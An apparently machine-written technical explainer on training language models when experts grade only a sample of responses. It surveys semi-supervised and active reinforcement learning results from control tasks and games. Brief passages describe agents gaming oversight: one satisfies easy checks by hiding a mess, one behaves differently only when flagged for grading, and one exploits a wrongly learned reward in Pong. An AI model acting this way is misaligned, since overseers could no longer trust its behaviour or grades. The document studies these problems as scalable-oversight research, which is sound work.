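# Do results on intermittently observed rewards carry over to language models graded by experts on a sample of responses?

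## The question and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers routinely train large language models this way, and a person or a program has to supply the scores. Suppose a developer wants a model to give better medical answers. The model writes 100,000 answers during training, but the hired physicians can grade only 2,000, so the other 98,000 get no grade.

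One way around the shortage is to have physicians write down in advance what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, a test of health conversations that *Medmarks* (2026) includes in its suite of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, which a judge model applies to the answers. The problem is harder when the developer wants experts to grade the answers directly but can get those grades for only a sample.

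Researchers have trained agents in simulated control tasks and games while showing them only part of their rewards, and some of those agents learned well from a small share. The question is whether those results predict what happens when experts grade whole responses from a language model, but only a sample of them. No published study appears to have varied the fraction of randomly selected responses that human experts grade during language-model training. Any answer must therefore be inferred from related experiments, and its reliability depends on how closely the two situations match.

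### How a grade changes a model

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In pole balancing, a standard control exercise, a cart slides left and right to keep a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls or time runs out. For a language model, an episode is one whole response, or one whole run if the model is an agent that uses tools over many turns.

A step reward is a reward attached to a single action within an episode. The pole-balancing agent usually earns a point for every step the pole stays up, so an episode of 200 steps yields 200 rewards. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and one could call each token an action, but nobody grades tokens one at a time. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and treats the full response as a single action, since the reward belongs to the full response. One exception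 is a variant tried in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, in which a trained network scored each step of the reasoning.

The reward then has to change the model. A policy gradient method makes sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned, and the oldest and simplest version is REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

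Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to that response. The term on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make *y* more likely. *R* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The difference *R* − *b*, called the advantage, sets how far the parameters move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses, which training approximates from samples.

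If grades run from 1 to 10 and the baseline *b* is zero, each update raises the probability of the graded answer, even if the answer is bad. Good answers gain on bad ones only because their updates are larger. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and removes much of the noise. A running average of all past rewards is good enough, but Ahmadian and colleagues got better results by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using the average reward of the others as the baseline for each.

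Group-relative training, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, rests on a similar comparison. The model writes a group of *G* responses to one prompt, each response receives a reward, and the advantage of response *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets that advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are correct, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through this term. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers agree, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A single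 wrong answer among eight gets −2.65, while a wrong answer in an evenly split group gets −1.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same formula. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each response, for instance against a stored correct answer. A program can grade every response in every group. When physicians grade only 2% of answers, the rest have no reward, and the formula as written does not cover them.

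That is where a reward model comes in: a second network, trained on graded examples, that predicts the grade of ungraded ones. In the common recipe people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

where *r* is the network's score, *y*₊ the response that people preferred, *y*₋ the other, and σ a function that squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. With direct grades instead of comparisons, the network can learn to predict the grade itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing and simulated-robot agents on a learned reward of this sort, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. In the medical case the 2,000 graded answers would train the reward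 model, and its predictions would stand in for the other 98,000 grades.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the partly graded case in a 2016 essay, *Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. He divided training into labelled episodes, where the learner sees its reward, and unlabelled episodes, where its action still has a true value but the learner never finds out what it was. The objective is for the learner to do well on both kinds of episode.

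Labels can be random or requested. With random labels, each episode has some fixed probability of being labeled. With requested labels, known in machine learning as active learning, the learner chooses which episodes to have labeled. The medical case is a random-label problem if the developer draws the 2,000 answers at random, and a requested-label problem if the training system sends the physicians the answers for which its uncertainty is highest.

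Christiano also proposed scoring methods by *N* + 1000*F*, where *N* counts all episodes and *F* counts the episodes with feedback. A method that learns the task at a lower total is better. The medical run comes to 100,000 + 1,000 × 2,000, or 2.1 million, and the grades make up 95% of that. Grading every answer would bring the total to 100.1 million. The factor of 1,000 is stipulated, and it weights one judgement as heavily as a thousand attempts. The real ratio could be a good deal higher when a physician's careful reading is compared with the computing cost of a few paragraphs of text. The grading rate that minimises the total depends on how much learning slows when fewer answers are graded, which has to be found by experiment.

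Later that year Christiano, Dario Amodei and others presented the idea in a more widely read paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They were concerned with what they called scalable oversight. A person cannot examine everything an agent does, so training relies on signals that are easy to check, such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?", and an agent can satisfy those without doing the job. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning was their framework for making good use of a small amount of thorough evaluation. They also thought it might encourage agents to be open about what they had done. An agent that uses the easily checked signals to predict the rare thorough evaluations has reason to keep those signals accurate, and hiding a mess under the rug would make them less accurate.

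Their definition is looser than Christiano's in that the agent sees its reward "on a small fraction of the timesteps or episodes", which covers both missing rewards for single steps and missing grades for whole attempts. Only the second kind applies to a language model that gets one grade per response.

The paper's baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which it predicts will be very slow. The goal is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label. The paper lists several ways to use the unlabelled episodes. One is to train a reward predictor to score them, and to improve that predictor with semi-supervised or active learning. Another is to learn from them how the environment behaves, since an agent that never sees its score still sees what happens after each action. There is a lot to learn this way in a game or a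 robot simulation, but almost nothing for a model writing a single response, because each token's only effect is to be added to the text. An agent that uses tools and web pages falls somewhere in between.

They also suggested a first experiment on pole balancing or a swinging pendulum, in which the agent would see the reward on only a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it still learns nearly as fast. They thought success quite likely because the reward structure in such tasks is so simple. They proposed moving next to Atari games, then to tasks with more complicated rewards that a human might supply directly, so the original proposal already treated an easy success on a simple task as a first step.

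*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) took up the requested-label branch. In its setup, the learner incurs a fixed query cost each time it looks at a reward. It must maximise total reward, seen and unseen, minus total query cost. The cost of feedback is therefore measured in reward, rather than in episodes as in Christiano's work. In the simplest setting, repeated choice among a few options with fixed average payoffs, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good. This plan is poorly suited to a language model in training, because the model's answers keep changing and old grades apply to answers it no longer writes.

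The meaning of "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has changed. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use it for an agent that has a reward function in some settings and none in others, as a robot might in an instrumented laboratory and then outside it. Rewards are therefore missing from entire settings. When rewards are missing at random, some labeled examples are close to each unlabeled one, so a method's success in that case is weak evidence that it will work when entire settings have no rewards.

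### The rate, the labels and the episodes

Claims of the form "the agent learned from 10% of its rewards" conflate the rate at which rewards are observed with the number of labels, which changes with the number of episodes even when the rate is fixed. The observation rate, *p*, is the share of steps or episodes whose reward the learner sees. For a language model, the equivalent is the grading rate, the share of generated responses that an expert grades. The number of labels is the rate multiplied by the number of episodes, or *F* = *pN* in Christiano's notation.

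*DeepSeekMath* trained a language model on a set of about 144,000 questions. The model wrote 64 responses to each question drawn, so one full pass through the set would produce about 9.2 million responses. For comparison, the pole-balancing row below assumes a short run of 1,000 episodes.

| Case | Episodes | Rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, short run | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Medical answers, the physicians' budget | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
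| Medical answers at a higher rate | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| One pass at DeepSeekMath's scale | 9.2 million | 10% | about 920,000 |
| The same pass on the physicians' budget | 9.2 million | 0.02% | 2,000 |

Ten per cent is a hundred labels in one row and nearly a million in another. The physicians' 2,000 grades make up 2% of one run and 0.02% of another, for the same amount of work.

An experimenter can also lower *p* in two ways. One is to keep the number of episodes fixed and hide more rewards, which reduces the number of labels. The other is to keep the number of labels fixed and run more episodes, which gives the learner the same amount of feedback plus extra unlabelled practice. Success in the second case shows that the extra episodes did no harm and perhaps helped, but it is little evidence that the learner can manage with less feedback. To carry a result from a game to a language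 model, one needs to know the rate, the label count, the length of training and whether the rate applies to steps or episodes. At a 10% rate per step, a pole-balancing agent still sees about 20 rewards in a 200-step episode, whereas at a 10% rate per episode it sees none in nine episodes out of ten.

### Hidden, zero, delayed and noisy rewards

A hidden reward still exists and counts even though the learner does not see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The learner stops receiving rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The paper's formalism places a "monitor" between the environment and the learner. At each step, the monitor returns either the true reward or a special symbol, ⊥, which means "not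 observed" and is not a number.

Software often has no such symbol, so a missing grade can easily end up as a 0. Suppose a physician grades one of four equally good answers to a prompt and gives it a 1. If the other three are recorded as 0, the GRPO formula returns +1.73 for the graded answer and −0.58 for each of the rest. With plain REINFORCE and truly random selection of which answers to grade, such errors cancel on average. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to *p* times its size, and individual updates become noisier relative to it. The errors no longer cancel when the chance of being graded depends on the answer. If physicians tend to skip long answers, for example, recording the missing grades as 0 trains the model to avoid long answers.

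Sparse rewards are also different from unobserved ones. In a sparse task most rewards are zero, but the learner sees each zero and can learn from it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difference with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. A common strategy is to assume that anything untested is excellent and try it. This works when the agent can see all rewards, because it learns that the small coin is worth little, moves on and eventually finds the large one. The strategy fails when the coins' values are hidden unless the agent first presses a button, which carries a penalty. The agent takes the small coin without seeing its value, so it still assumes the coin is excellent and returns to it forever because it is closer. Adding frequent, informative rewards along the corridor, which is the remedy for sparse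 rewards, does not fix this.

Random grading avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to do anything, such as press a button, for an answer to have a chance of being graded. This holds only if the sample is drawn from everything the model writes. If experts never see some class of answers, the learner cannot find out whether those answers are the best or the worst. Kazemipour and colleagues call such problems unsolvable and assume the worst about whatever is never observed.

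A delayed reward is still observed eventually. Delay has two senses in this literature, and both apply to language models. In the first, a single grade comes at the end of a long response, so it is unclear which part of the response was responsible for it. In the second, a physician's grade may arrive days after the model wrote the answer, when further training has already changed the model. Krueger and colleagues assume there is no delay of the second kind, and note that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is itself expensive.

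A noisy reward is one that the learner sees but that is partly wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* places noisy hints about the correct evaluation under a separate approach, distant supervision, which it treats as a complement to the semi-supervised approach. In practice, hidden and noisy rewards occur in the same training run. Physicians disagree with one another, so even the 2,000 grades contain error. Once a reward model fills in the other 98,000, the learner has a reward for every answer, but most of those rewards are guesses whose errors may all lean the same way.

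## What agents in control tasks and games did when rewards were partly hidden

### How few labels were enough

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them any reward. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and training excluded the pairs they couldn't judge.

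Each clip lasted one to two seconds, or 25 steps in Atari. A judgment about a whole clip doesn't show which steps were responsible for it, so the researchers' reward model, the reward predictor, assigned a reward to every step. They trained it with the usual comparison loss, scoring each clip by its total predicted reward. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for one clip and 1 for the other, the first clip has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised the predicted reward, so the agent learned from an estimated reward at every step.

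On eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, agents trained on 700 human comparisons of clips per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and tested 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons. With 1,400, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this may be because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high score, which makes it easier to learn from.

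The seven Atari games were harder, and results varied between them. With 3,300 labels from the program, the agent matched or nearly matched the one trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. It came close on Seaquest and Qbert but took longer, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never caught up. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, and people gave credit for any progress towards passing one. Each human result comes from a single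 run, so the differences between games could partly be luck.

The often-repeated figure of "less than 1%" holds for Atari. The 5,500 comparisons each covered two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.55%. This isn't quite an observation rate in the sense of *p*, because nobody saw the reward for any step and each judgement covered 50 steps jointly. There was about one judgement per 9,000 training steps.

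For several reasons, labels in these tasks achieved more than a physician's grades would. The true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of distances, positions and speeds, and Christiano and colleagues remark that a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks alone. Contractors needed a one- or two-sentence description of the task and three to five seconds per comparison. Some 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing for the same run. The researchers concluded that using even fewer labels would save little more. With physicians, labels would make up most of the cost, so there would be good reason to use fewer.

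In many control tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn from the ending that something went wrong. The experiment by Christiano and colleagues was stricter than most because it removed such endings and blacked out the on-screen score in the games, leaving human feedback as the only guide. The first test that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed, pole balancing with rewards on 10% of episodes, also gives away the reward through episode endings. The agent earns one point per step, so an episode's length equals its score. A learner needs only a few labelled episodes to discover this, and can then work out the scores of the other 90%. The length of a medical answer is not a comparable guide to its quality.

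### When the labels came and which episodes got them

A single percentage also hides the timing. In Atari the researchers collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent before learning began. After that they lowered the labelling rate roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T+5{,}000{,}000}$$

where *T* is the number of frames so far. The rate had halved by 5 million frames and was down to about one eleventh by 50 million. In the robotics tasks a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained agent, and the rate then halved by 2 million frames. The predictor needs to be decent early on, when a bad one could set the agent on a course from which it doesn't recover, but it also has to keep up as the agent reaches situations that the early clips never contained. For the second purpose, the Atari predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels.

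Christiano and colleagues also gave the predictor about the same number of comparisons but collected all of them at the start. Performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The predictor had learned part of the true reward from clips of a beginner's play, and the agent then maximised that part. Since the label counts were nearly equal, the difference in results came from when the labels were collected. For the medical model, this is a reason to spread the 2,000 grades over training instead of collecting them all from the first batch of answers.

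Which episodes carry labels also matters, and the clearest evidence comes from a toy world. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) placed an agent on a 5×5 grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost, in random positions. Each episode ends when the agent reaches either square or after 32 steps. The agent gets +1 for reaching Diamond, −1 for reaching Ghost and 0 for running out of time, with a discount for slow arrivals. Each episode has one outcome, so the reward is closer to a grade for a whole response than the step rewards of most control tasks are.

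At the start of each episode, every special square independently gets a flag with probability *p*, the oversight level. The training process can identify which of the two squares the agent reached only if that square is flagged. Otherwise, it detects only that the agent reached one of them. The agent can see the flags.

One baseline, data filtering, trained only on episodes with known outcomes. Below 40% oversight it failed to learn the right behaviour, and at 10% oversight, more training didn't help. Another baseline, oracle filtering, had access to every outcome, which the environment's rules don't allow, but trained on only a random share *p* of the episodes. It eventually learned to go to Diamond in nearly all cases. Both baselines ignored most of the data, but at the same oversight level only oracle filtering succeeded.

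At 10% oversight, Diamond has no flag in 90% of layouts. If the agent correctly goes to Diamond in one of those layouts, the outcome is unknown and data filtering discards the episode. The only episodes it keeps from these layouts are those where the agent walks into a flagged Ghost and gets −1, or wanders until time runs out and gets 0. Every success in the training data therefore comes from the other 10% of layouts, where the agent can see a flag on Diamond, so the agent cannot learn from the data to ignore the flag. Oracle filtering keeps or discards episodes at random, regardless of where the agent went, so successes from flagged and unflagged layouts remain in their true proportions.

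Oracle filtering selects episodes for labelling purely at random, whereas in data filtering the flags are placed at random but the agent's behaviour then determines whether the episode gets a label. A developer who randomly draws 2,000 of 100,000 finished answers for grading is using the oracle's method, while one whose physicians grade only certain kinds of answer is closer to data filtering. The failure of data filtering is therefore not evidence against a low grading rate. The oracle's success also doesn't show that a small number of grades is enough, because the gridworld run was very long.

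Cloud and colleagues trained for 20,000 updates on 512 parallel copies of the environment, with 32 steps per copy in each update, or about 10 million runs in total. If most of them ended on one of the two squares, even 1% oversight produced something like 100,000 labels. The agent, Diamond and Ghost can occupy at most 15,000 combinations of squares, so there were about seven labels per possible layout. The physicians' 2,000 grades would have to cover a far larger space of questions and answers.

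### What filled the gaps

The oracle was slow and learned nothing from the episodes it dropped. Gradient routing, the method Cloud and colleagues were testing, uses every episode. Its network contains two sub-networks and a gate that mixes their outputs. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either special square, which the training process can always check. When the training process also knows which square the agent reached, the update passes only through the sub-network assigned to that square, and the gate learns to rely on that sub-network. Otherwise, the update passes through the whole network. After training, the researchers fix the gate so that only the Diamond sub-network acts. The agent can therefore learn to navigate from unlabelled episodes, while the labelled ones separate what it learns about each square into its own sub-network.

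At 1% oversight, this agent performed better than data filtering and a naive method that counted every unknown outcome as a success. At 5%, it did about as well as those methods with six times as much oversight. At 10%, the oracle needed three to four times as many training steps to catch up with it, but with enough training the oracle reached a return about 0.2 higher. The Diamond sub-network almost never heads for Ghost, but it will walk onto Ghost when Ghost lies on the shortest route to Diamond.

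The unlabelled episodes were useful because an easily obtained signal, "the agent reached something", covered half of the task. How well the method would work without such a signal is unknown, and Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow. The naive method had the same signal but rewarded an unflagged Ghost as much as a Diamond. Its agent therefore avoided Ghost when it saw a flag and otherwise went to the nearer square, a small example of an agent behaving differently when graded.

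Learned estimates can also mislead an agent, even when it observes rewards often. Parisi and colleagues, who devised the corridor with two coins, ran agents in several small mazes with one large coin and some distracting small ones. In the simplest variant, the agent did not have to press a button or take a penalty to see rewards. Each nonzero reward was hidden at random half the time, and zeros were always visible. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. When a reward was hidden, they substituted their current estimate of it, which started as a random number close to zero and changed only when they saw a real reward.

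Agents using standard exploration strategies learned fairly quickly when all rewards were visible. When half the rewards were hidden, most runs ended in inferior behaviour, especially in the harder mazes. Wrong early estimates of the missing rewards distorted the values that determined where the agent went next, so it stayed away from the places where it could have corrected those estimates. Parisi and colleagues avoided this problem by separating exploration from reward. Their agent regularly sought out the combination of situation and action it had tried least, regardless of estimated value, and hiding rewards hardly affected it.

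These agents failed even though they saw half of their non-zero rewards, whereas Christiano and colleagues' agents succeeded with human judgement on about half a per cent of their steps. The tasks, algorithms and kinds of feedback all differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of how often feedback is given. It does show that a percentage from one experiment can't be used to predict the result of another. In the mazes, the problem was that the agent tried too few paths, and collecting more labels on those paths would have helped little.

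Kazemipour and colleagues tested an agent that saw some rewards only 5% of the time and others never. The agent moves around a grid with a treasure chest, a smaller prize and a snake. It sees rewards only when a monitor is on, which it controls with a button, and it incurs a penalty of 0.2 for each step with the monitor on. In one version, the monitor shows every reward except those on a few squares, which are never revealed. In the other, those squares stay hidden and the monitor shows each remaining reward at random, 5% of the time. The learning algorithm counts how often it has seen the reward for each action in each situation. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ to its estimate, where *N* is that count, so that the agent favors actions whose rewards it has rarely seen. A visit without a visible reward changes neither the count nor the bonus. The algorithm also assumes the worst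 about rewards it has never seen and sets aside some episodes only to look for them.

Over 30 runs, this agent learned to reach the chest and avoid the squares with permanently hidden rewards at both rates, but much more slowly at 5%. The earlier method of Parisi and colleagues did not learn to do this. It started with random guesses about the rewards that never appear, and because nothing corrected those guesses, it kept returning to those squares. When the researchers told the new algorithm in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps at the 5% rate. The developer of a language model has the equivalent information, since whoever randomly selects responses for grading knows exactly how the selection works.

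### When the agent pays to look

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at each step whether seeing its reward is worth a fee, so the observation rate is a result of training. Krueger and colleagues tested several rules for making this decision over 4,096 episodes, both in choices among a few options and in tiny environments such as a ten-step chain. In the chain with a high fee, an agent that never observed a reward did remarkably well. A good score after fees may therefore come mostly from avoiding fees and from the agent's initial assumptions, with little contribution from feedback.

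If every route through an environment passes through the same first step, the reward for that step cannot affect any choice, so observing it is not worth any penalty. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built a small environment in which the first two actions are forced and only the third is a real decision. Their agent plans by simulating many possible futures, including ones in which it accepts a penalty to observe a reward and later uses what it learned. Over 20 episodes, it observed rewards only for the third action. A rough equivalent in group-relative training of a language model is a prompt where all the responses would earn the same grade, since their advantages would all be zero.

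Many standard methods fail completely when agents are charged a fee to see a reward. Optimistic agents never choose to look, just as they never pressed the button in the corridor. A trial-and-error learner learns never to look because any action scores lower with the fee than without it. The planning method that Schulze and Evans started from also did little better than random choice in a test with two options that gave rewards 20% and 80% of the time, a fee of 0.5 and at most 40 rounds. It seldom looked because its simulations rarely went on to use what a look would have revealed. With more than about 15 rounds, the improved version scored close to what an agent would get by looking three times, with the fees deducted, and then always choosing the better option.

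They also compared their planner's choices of what to label with a much simpler rule, which requests the reward for the first *N* tries of each action in each situation and never again. Over 25 random environments with five situations and three actions, the planner scored 60.2 on average and the simple rule 55.7. In a larger environment with ten situations and 50 episodes, the planner scored 32.9 and the rule 42.9, because the planner had to search a far larger set of possibilities with the same number of simulations.

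The crude rule shows why an observation rate can be a poor summary. With 15 combinations of situation and action, the rule collects at most 15*N* labels, however long training lasts. If training runs ten times longer, the share of visible rewards falls to a tenth, but the agent loses nothing because it already has the information it needs. The number of labels per distinct situation is what has to be large enough. This works because the situations recur exactly and their average rewards stay fixed. A language model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so it has to apply what it learns from graded answers to similar ones.

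Christiano and colleagues also selected which clips people labeled, though by a different test. They trained three predictors on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Some tasks went better when they selected pairs at random instead. Their headline results therefore come from selected labels, but the selection doesn't seem to be the main reason they needed so few. That is mildly encouraging for a developer who prefers to select at random.

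### Whether learning slows in proportion

The theory gives one simple relation between observation rate and training time. Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their algorithm acts worse than a chosen tolerance ε for no more than about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{5}\,\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of situations and actions, *H* is the maximum length of an episode, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The observation rate enters through ρ, the lowest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. Going from 100% to 5% multiplies the bound by 20. They also showed, for the simpler problem of repeated choice among fixed options, that no algorithm can escape the factor 1/ρ in the worst case.

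That factor can be understood as the extra visits an agent needs to collect the same number of labels. If an agent needs to see a reward 50 times to be sure of it, and sees it on one visit in 20, it has to visit about 1,000 times. In the notation *F* = *pN*, the required *F* stays at 50 and *N* grows as *p* shrinks. On this account, the harm comes from having too few labels, whatever the rate, so a developer can make up for a low rate by running more episodes.

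The bound is a worst-case guarantee for environments with a finite number of states, and an algorithm of this kind learns nothing about one reward from seeing another. Kazemipour and colleagues and Parisi and colleagues both leave larger and continuous environments to future work. A neural reward predictor uses labelled behaviour to estimate rewards for unlabelled behaviour, and when it does this well, the agent can learn faster than the proportional slowdown implies. The predictor can also fail in a way the bound doesn't cover. In Pong, the agent kept maximising a wrong reward, and longer training didn't fix this.

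For repeated choice among a few options, Krueger and colleagues report that worst-case regret, meaning the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, grows as $n^{2/3}$ over *n* rounds when the agent is charged a fee for each reward it observes, and as $n^{1/2}$ when observation is free. For 10,000 rounds that is about 464 against 100, again without constants. When two options are nearly equal, an ordinary learner loses almost nothing by continuing to compare them. A learner charged for observations loses the full fee at every comparison, however small the difference between the options. This bound describes an agent that chooses when to observe, so it doesn't apply directly to grades given to randomly selected responses.

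These results don't establish a single scaling law. Fitting one would require running the same task at many observation rates, and separately varying the number of labels and the length of training. The label counts of 350, 700 and 1,400 in the robotics tasks come closest to a series for neural networks in control, and the oversight levels in the gridworld form another. In each series, more labels also meant a higher observation rate, because the runs did not get correspondingly longer, so the two effects can't be separated. The gridworld test layouts also carried flags at the same rate as the training layouts, and Cloud and colleagues note that the baselines improved at high oversight largely because more of the test layouts had flags. The evidence is therefore a set of scattered points, plus a worst-case bound for small enumerable problems. It supports the claim that a low observation rate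 can be enough when the labels are numerous relative to the task, keep coming as behaviour changes and don't depend on what the agent did, but it doesn't give a percentage to use for a language model.

| Experiment | What the agent could not see | Share or number seen | How labels were allotted | What filled the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | All step rewards; people compared 1.5-second clips | 700 comparisons | By predictor disagreement, at a falling rate | Learned reward for every step | Nearly matched the true reward |
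| Same study, Atari | All step rewards; people compared 25-step clips | 5,500 comparisons, under 1% of steps | By predictor disagreement, at a falling rate | Learned reward for every step | From failure to better than the true reward, depending on the game |
| Cloud and colleagues, data filtering | Which square ended the episode | Flags on a share *p* of squares | Random flags, but the label depended on where the agent went | Nothing; unknown episodes discarded | Failed below 40% |
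| Same study, oracle filtering | Whole episodes | 10% of episodes | At random | Nothing; other episodes discarded | Learned, but slowly |
| Same study, gradient routing | Which square ended the episode | Flags on 1%, 5% or 10% of squares | As for data filtering | A reward for reaching either square | Beat both feasible baselines |
| Parisi and colleagues, random monitor | Non-zero step rewards | 50%; zeros always visible | At random | A running estimate of each reward | Standard exploration often failed; visiting the least-tried options worked |
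| Kazemipour and colleagues, button monitor | Step rewards | 100% or 5% with the monitor on, none with it off; some squares never | At random once the agent had switched it on | Estimates from past sightings; the worst case if never seen | Learned at both rates, much more slowly at 5% |
| Krueger and colleagues | Step rewards, unless the agent paid | The agent's choice | On request | Estimates from prior assumptions and past looks | No single rule was best everywhere |
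| Schulze and Evans | Step rewards, unless the agent paid | The agent's choice | On request | Simulated futures based on past looks | Near the best possible in very small tasks, worse than a crude rule in a larger one |

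## Missing step rewards compared with missing grades for whole responses

Most of the agents in control tasks and games could miss the reward for one step and still see the reward for the next, but a language model that gets one grade per response sees no reward at all for a response if that grade is missing. How much this matters depends on how the reward is spread over the episode, and a short calculation shows the size of the effect.

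### The noise that hiding adds

Suppose an episode has *T* steps with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$ that add up to the return *R*. The learner sees each reward with probability *p*, independently of the others. To estimate the return, it divides every visible reward by *p*, so that a reward with a one-in-ten chance of being seen counts ten times. With $o_t = 1$ for a visible reward and $o_t = 0$ for a hidden one, the estimate is

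$$\hat R_{\text{step}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{o_t}{p}\, r_t$$

The factor $o_t/p$ averages 1, so the estimate is right on average. The factor equals 1/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of (1−*p*)/*p*. Since the draws are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{step}}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2$$

If one draw decides whether the learner sees the whole return, the estimate is *oR*/*p* and the added variance is

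$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{whole}}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,R^2$$

At *p* = 0.1, the factor multiplying the squares is 9 in both cases. If there are 1,000 steps with equal rewards of *R*/1,000, the squares add up to *R*²/1,000, so hiding steps adds a standard deviation of 3*R*/√1,000, or about 0.09*R*, while hiding whole returns adds 3*R*. For a true return of 1,000, the estimate usually falls between 900 and 1,100 when steps are hidden, but when whole returns are hidden it is 0 nine times out of ten and 10,000 the tenth time.

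The extra noise matters only relative to how much returns already vary between episodes. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30% of the average return, hiding 90% of the step rewards raises the total variance by about 11%, and the learner can compensate with about 11% more episodes. For whole returns, the figure of 3*R* is too pessimistic, because the learner can subtract a baseline *b* before dividing by *p*. The added variance then depends on (*R* − *b*)² instead of *R*². Even with a perfect baseline, though, hiding 90% of the returns makes the total variance ten times as large, so the learner needs ten times as many episodes. It therefore needs about as many graded episodes as before, and the ungraded ones don't help. Kazemipour and colleagues' worst-case bound gives the same proportional slowdown.

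The advantage of step rewards comes entirely from spreading the return over many steps. The ratio $R^2/\sum r_t^2$ is the effective number of equal rewards. It is 1,000 in the example, 10 if the same return arrives in ten equal rewards, and 1 if all of it arrives at the last step. In that last case, $\sum r_t^2 = R^2$ and the two formulas are identical. The learner may see 10% of all step rewards, but nearly all of those are zeros, and it sees the one nonzero reward in only 10% of episodes. The same is always true of a language model with one grade per response, however many tokens the response has.

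Hiding step rewards can even add more noise than hiding whole returns when the step rewards have opposite signs. If 500 steps earn +1 and 490 earn −1, the return is 10 but the squared rewards add up to 990. At *p* = 0.1, hiding steps adds a standard deviation of 94, while hiding whole returns adds only 30. The calculation also assumes that the learner sees or misses each reward separately. If a supervisor watches all of some episodes and none of others, the step rewards in an episode are either all seen or all missing, and the formula for whole returns applies.

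### What the learner gets from a step or response without a reward

Many control agents train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each situation. A common way to train it is to move its estimate for the current situation towards

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where *V* is the critic's estimate and $s_{t+1}$ the situation that came next. A walking robot takes hundreds of similar strides in an episode. If it doesn't see the reward for one stride, it probably sees the reward for a similar one, and the critic can apply what it learned there to both. An action that leads to a promising situation can get credit for that even when its own reward is invisible.

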